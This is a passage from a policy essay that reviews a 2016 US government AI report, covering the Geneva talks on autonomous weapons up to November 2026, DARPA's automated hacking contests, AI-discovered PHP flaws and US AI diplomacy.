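The review conference of December 2016 created an expert group, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Human Rights Watch (2024) judged that the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had produced no substantive outcome, and accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule.

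Supporters of a treaty therefore also went to the UN General Assembly in New York, which votes by majority but can't bind states. Its disarmament committee adopted a first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, with 164 votes in favour, five against and eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly listed India and Russia among the opponents and China and Israel among those abstaining; the United States was in neither group. Support fell to 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then rose to 163 on 29 October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

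The United States became more opposed to such resolutions under Trump. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that it voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general in November 2025, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, after supporting a similar text in 2024. Its delegation feared that the resolution was a first step towards a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States also opposed a resolution that called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons when AI is used in command systems. Biden's framework had imposed much the same rule on American agencies a year earlier, so the United States seems to have objected at least partly to who makes the rules.

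In 2023 the states meeting in Geneva told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let them work on a text without first settling whether it would be a treaty. Beginning in 2024, the group's Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

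The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 had failed to produce such a text. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but said a record number of states favoured binding rules.

### The decision of November 2026

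The next CCW review conference, from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with this work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. The United States, like Russia, wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

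Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Then the text shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, the sign for wording still in dispute. Alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" were on the table, and the new text would mostly clarify or codify existing law.
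- During Friday and the following night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The wording matters because a protocol to the CCW is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" may be a treaty, a code of conduct or a statement of intent. The states have until 2028 to draft one by consensus. According to the Associated Press, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Campaigners saw it as two more years of delay.

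Løvold's headline blamed both the United States and Russia, but the account of the last night is mostly about Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had helped weaken the draft earlier in the week. Because Russia refused, the United States did not have to decide whether to block a treaty mandate alone. The result could still lead to a non-binding document of the kind American diplomats proposed in 2016, or to a binding one.

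Løvold concluded that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

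## What did the report recommend on cybersecurity and AI diplomacy, and what followed?

The chapter's other three recommendations, on diplomacy (20), research cooperation (21) and cybersecurity (22), never caused a fight like the one over autonomous weapons.

The National Science and Technology Council argued that AI can improve cybersecurity, because designing and running a secure system takes a great deal of experts' time, and software that did some of their work could protect many more systems at much lower cost. It argued that AI also needs security. An attacker who tampers with a virus scanner's training data, for instance, could teach it to ignore a particular virus. In Recommendation 22, the council therefore advised agencies working on AI to consult security specialists, and agencies working on security to consult AI specialists.

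The council expected AI to help with attack as well as defence, but its examples were all defensive. It didn't discuss the obvious problem that criminals could also afford a tool cheap enough to check every hospital's software.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The council offered one piece of evidence, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven machines reached the final. DARPA gave the machines programs it had written for the contest, with hidden flaws, and allowed no human help. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a record of the event, lists 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

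David Brumley, who ran the company that built the winning machine, Mayhem, explained how it worked in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, found flaws mainly through fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down a particular path. If a flaw sits behind a check for one exact four-byte value, a fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per try, while symbolic execution can solve for the value. Fuzzing found 67% of the flaws Mayhem discovered, but often only after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the program.

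To prove that a flaw mattered, the machine had to write an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to break in. Then it had to repair the program without access to the source code. Mayhem added general protections throughout the program and a specific safety check at the flaw, then ran tests it had generated to make sure the program still worked.

The machines earned points for exploits that succeeded against their rivals, and for keeping their own programs secure, working and fast. DARPA also gave each machine's patches to the others, which could copy them or search them for flaws. Patching was therefore not always the best choice. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless it found signs of an attack.

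Mayhem won the $2 million first prize despite crashing more than halfway through, as Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Organizers of the hacking contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, then invited it to compete against fourteen human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, predicted in a statement from DARPA (2016) that any result "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. But it was only 1,321 points behind the next team, and Brumley noted that it had been ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

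The council cited the challenge two months later without mentioning the defeat. It claimed only that the results showed the "potential" of automated defence, which the defeat did not disprove. But the programs ran on an operating system made for the contest. Brumley's account of Mayhem also mentions no machine learning, so the challenge was better evidence for automation in general than for AI as most people now understand it.

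### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA tried again once large language models were available. Its AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023 and ended in August 2025 with a final lasting about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each of the seven finalists had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. Their machines searched real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The organizers had written most of these themselves so that a model couldn't recall them from its training data. Teams earned no points for attacking rivals. They could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for a patch, because a fix saves developers more work.

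Together the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task, but a "task" was any successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking several of these. The slides of DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put total spending on computing and models at $359,000. Divided by the 72 different flaws that the teams found, planted and real, that is about $5,000 each. This excludes the cost of building the machines, but it may still be cheap compared with months of expert labour.

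The finalists then searched software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which had placed third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. The council had expected automation to relieve a shortage of experts, and it partly has, but organizations still have to agree to use it.

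### The PHP flaws and the cryptography statement

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found one of the flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later using OpenAI and Google models.

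OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. It had used only generally available models, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers can use the same models and study the same history. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, added that researchers had noticed several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. AI-assisted researchers then developed working exploits.

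The defenders' lead was also narrower than OpenAI's account suggests. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports that within a week, attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and hackers linked to China had broken into a network connected to the US government.

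Whittaker still judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the affair had been an emergency or an overreaction. The low number of known break-ins can't settle that, because it may mean either that the flaws were hard to exploit or that the hurried response worked. Some of the response caused disruption itself, as Japanese banks went offline.

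In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Such a weakness can take years to repair because everyone who uses the method has to replace it, whereas a fix for a flaw in a program usually takes hours or weeks to write. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

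The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in a few laboratories. The PHP case supports that view, because two teams independently found one of the flaws within weeks of each other. It also shows why the agency might want more time. Once a flaw is published, people must try to repair their systems before others break into them, and cryptography takes much longer to repair.

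### Did agencies carry out Recommendation 22?

The government largely followed the report's recommendations on cybersecurity. In December 2019 the National Science and Technology Council made AI one of six priorities in its plan for federal cybersecurity research. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to test whether AI could find and fix flaws in government software. It also told agencies to assess how AI might make critical infrastructure easier to attack.

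The closest match to the report's cybersecurity recommendation was an order Biden issued on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, which had a section on "security with and in" AI. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back but only amended the cybersecurity order. In June 2025 he dropped its planned pilot project on defending energy infrastructure, but told security agencies to handle flaws in AI software through their normal procedures for managing vulnerabilities. A month later, his administration's AI Action Plan proposed a centre where infrastructure companies could share warnings about AI-related threats, and called for AI systems that are secure by design.

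These policies cover both AI's effect on cybersecurity and cybersecurity's effect on AI, as the council recommended, but the council's influence on them is doubtful. Recommendation 22 named no agency, deadline or measure of success, so almost any sensible plan would have satisfied it, and agencies had many other reasons to write one.

### What the council wanted from diplomacy

The council favored diplomacy partly because several AI breakthroughs had come from people and institutions in more than one country, and it thought governments could help them work together. It also hoped to apply AI to shared problems such as disaster response, climate change and wildlife trafficking. The State Department listed privacy, the safety of self-driving vehicles and long-term employment as policy issues to watch. Recommendation 20 called for a strategy and a fuller list of topics.

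American officials had already discussed AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy. The subject had also come up in the UN, the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The council didn't report what any of these talks had achieved. It wanted industry to lead on technical standards, with participants agreeing on voluntary rules by consensus.

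China was not among the six countries. The council mentioned the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons only two pages later, in the section on weapons. Its account of AI diplomacy was therefore mostly about science, commerce and social policy, and left out the one forum where governments were already arguing over whether to restrict a use of AI. A government-wide strategy could have covered both diplomacy and weapons, but the council didn't say whether it should.

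### Was there ever a government-wide strategy?

Trump's first administration did part of what the report had recommended. In February 2019 Trump launched the American AI Initiative, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) describes as a whole-of-government strategy. One of its six parts dealt with other countries and aimed to support American research, open foreign markets to American AI companies and protect the country's technological advantage.

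The same office took credit for leading the work on the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. The nonbinding principles call for AI that respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. A month later, the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them.

The initiative mostly concerned domestic research, data, regulation and workers, so it was at best a national strategy with a section on diplomacy. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still urged the government to write an international science and technology strategy, which suggests its members didn't think one existed.

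Biden gave more weight to shared safety rules. In a 2023 order, he told the State Department to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks, and the Commerce Department to write a plan for global engagement on standards, which it published in July 2024. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. China co-sponsored the resolution. That November, government institutes that test advanced models formed an international network, with the United States as its first chair.

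The State Department also published a strategy for cyberspace and digital policy in May 2024. It covers AI, but also subjects such as undersea cables and cybercrime, and it came from a single department.

The most direct follow-up to Recommendation 20 was in Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. It gave the State Department, working with other agencies, 120 days to produce a strategy for promoting international rules on AI. The strategy was to cover allies, competitors, the UN and the G7. The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, and no public version of the strategy seems to have appeared.

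### The Action Plan and competition with China

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the new administration declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that dozens of countries, including China, supported. In July it published its AI Action Plan, one of whose three parts covers diplomacy and security. That part is closer in form to Recommendation 20 than anything else the government has published. It covers many agencies and sets out American goals abroad: to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and persuade other countries to match American export controls.

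America's AI Action Plan says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. The OECD principles, which Trump's first administration had counted among its achievements, are also a voluntary code in very general language. The objection makes more sense as a worry about who writes such codes, since the plan also criticizes Chinese companies' influence over facial recognition standards.

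America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, left the details of diplomacy for later. It asked the State Department to prepare a strategic plan for an alliance of countries with matching controls on AI technology. The department doesn't appear to have published that plan, but in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain, three of the six countries listed in the 2016 report, were among the first members.

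Research cooperation has continued under the new aims. Britain signed a declaration on joint AI research with the first Trump administration in 2020. In autumn 2025, Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a technology agreement with the United States that includes AI research. The Japanese and South Korean agreements also commit the partners to promote AI exports and coordinate on protecting technology. Japanese laboratories may find American partners as willing to work with them as in 2016, but with more conditions about who else they work with.

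Competition was part of American AI policy before Trump's second term. The council listed "economic competitiveness" among the aims of AI diplomacy in 2016, and Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before the order on shared safety rules. Trump's administration has not always put the contest with China ahead of trade. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case. Supporters of the decision argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it catch up. They may be right about the chip market, but it is hard to ask allies to give up sales to China while American companies seek permission to make them.
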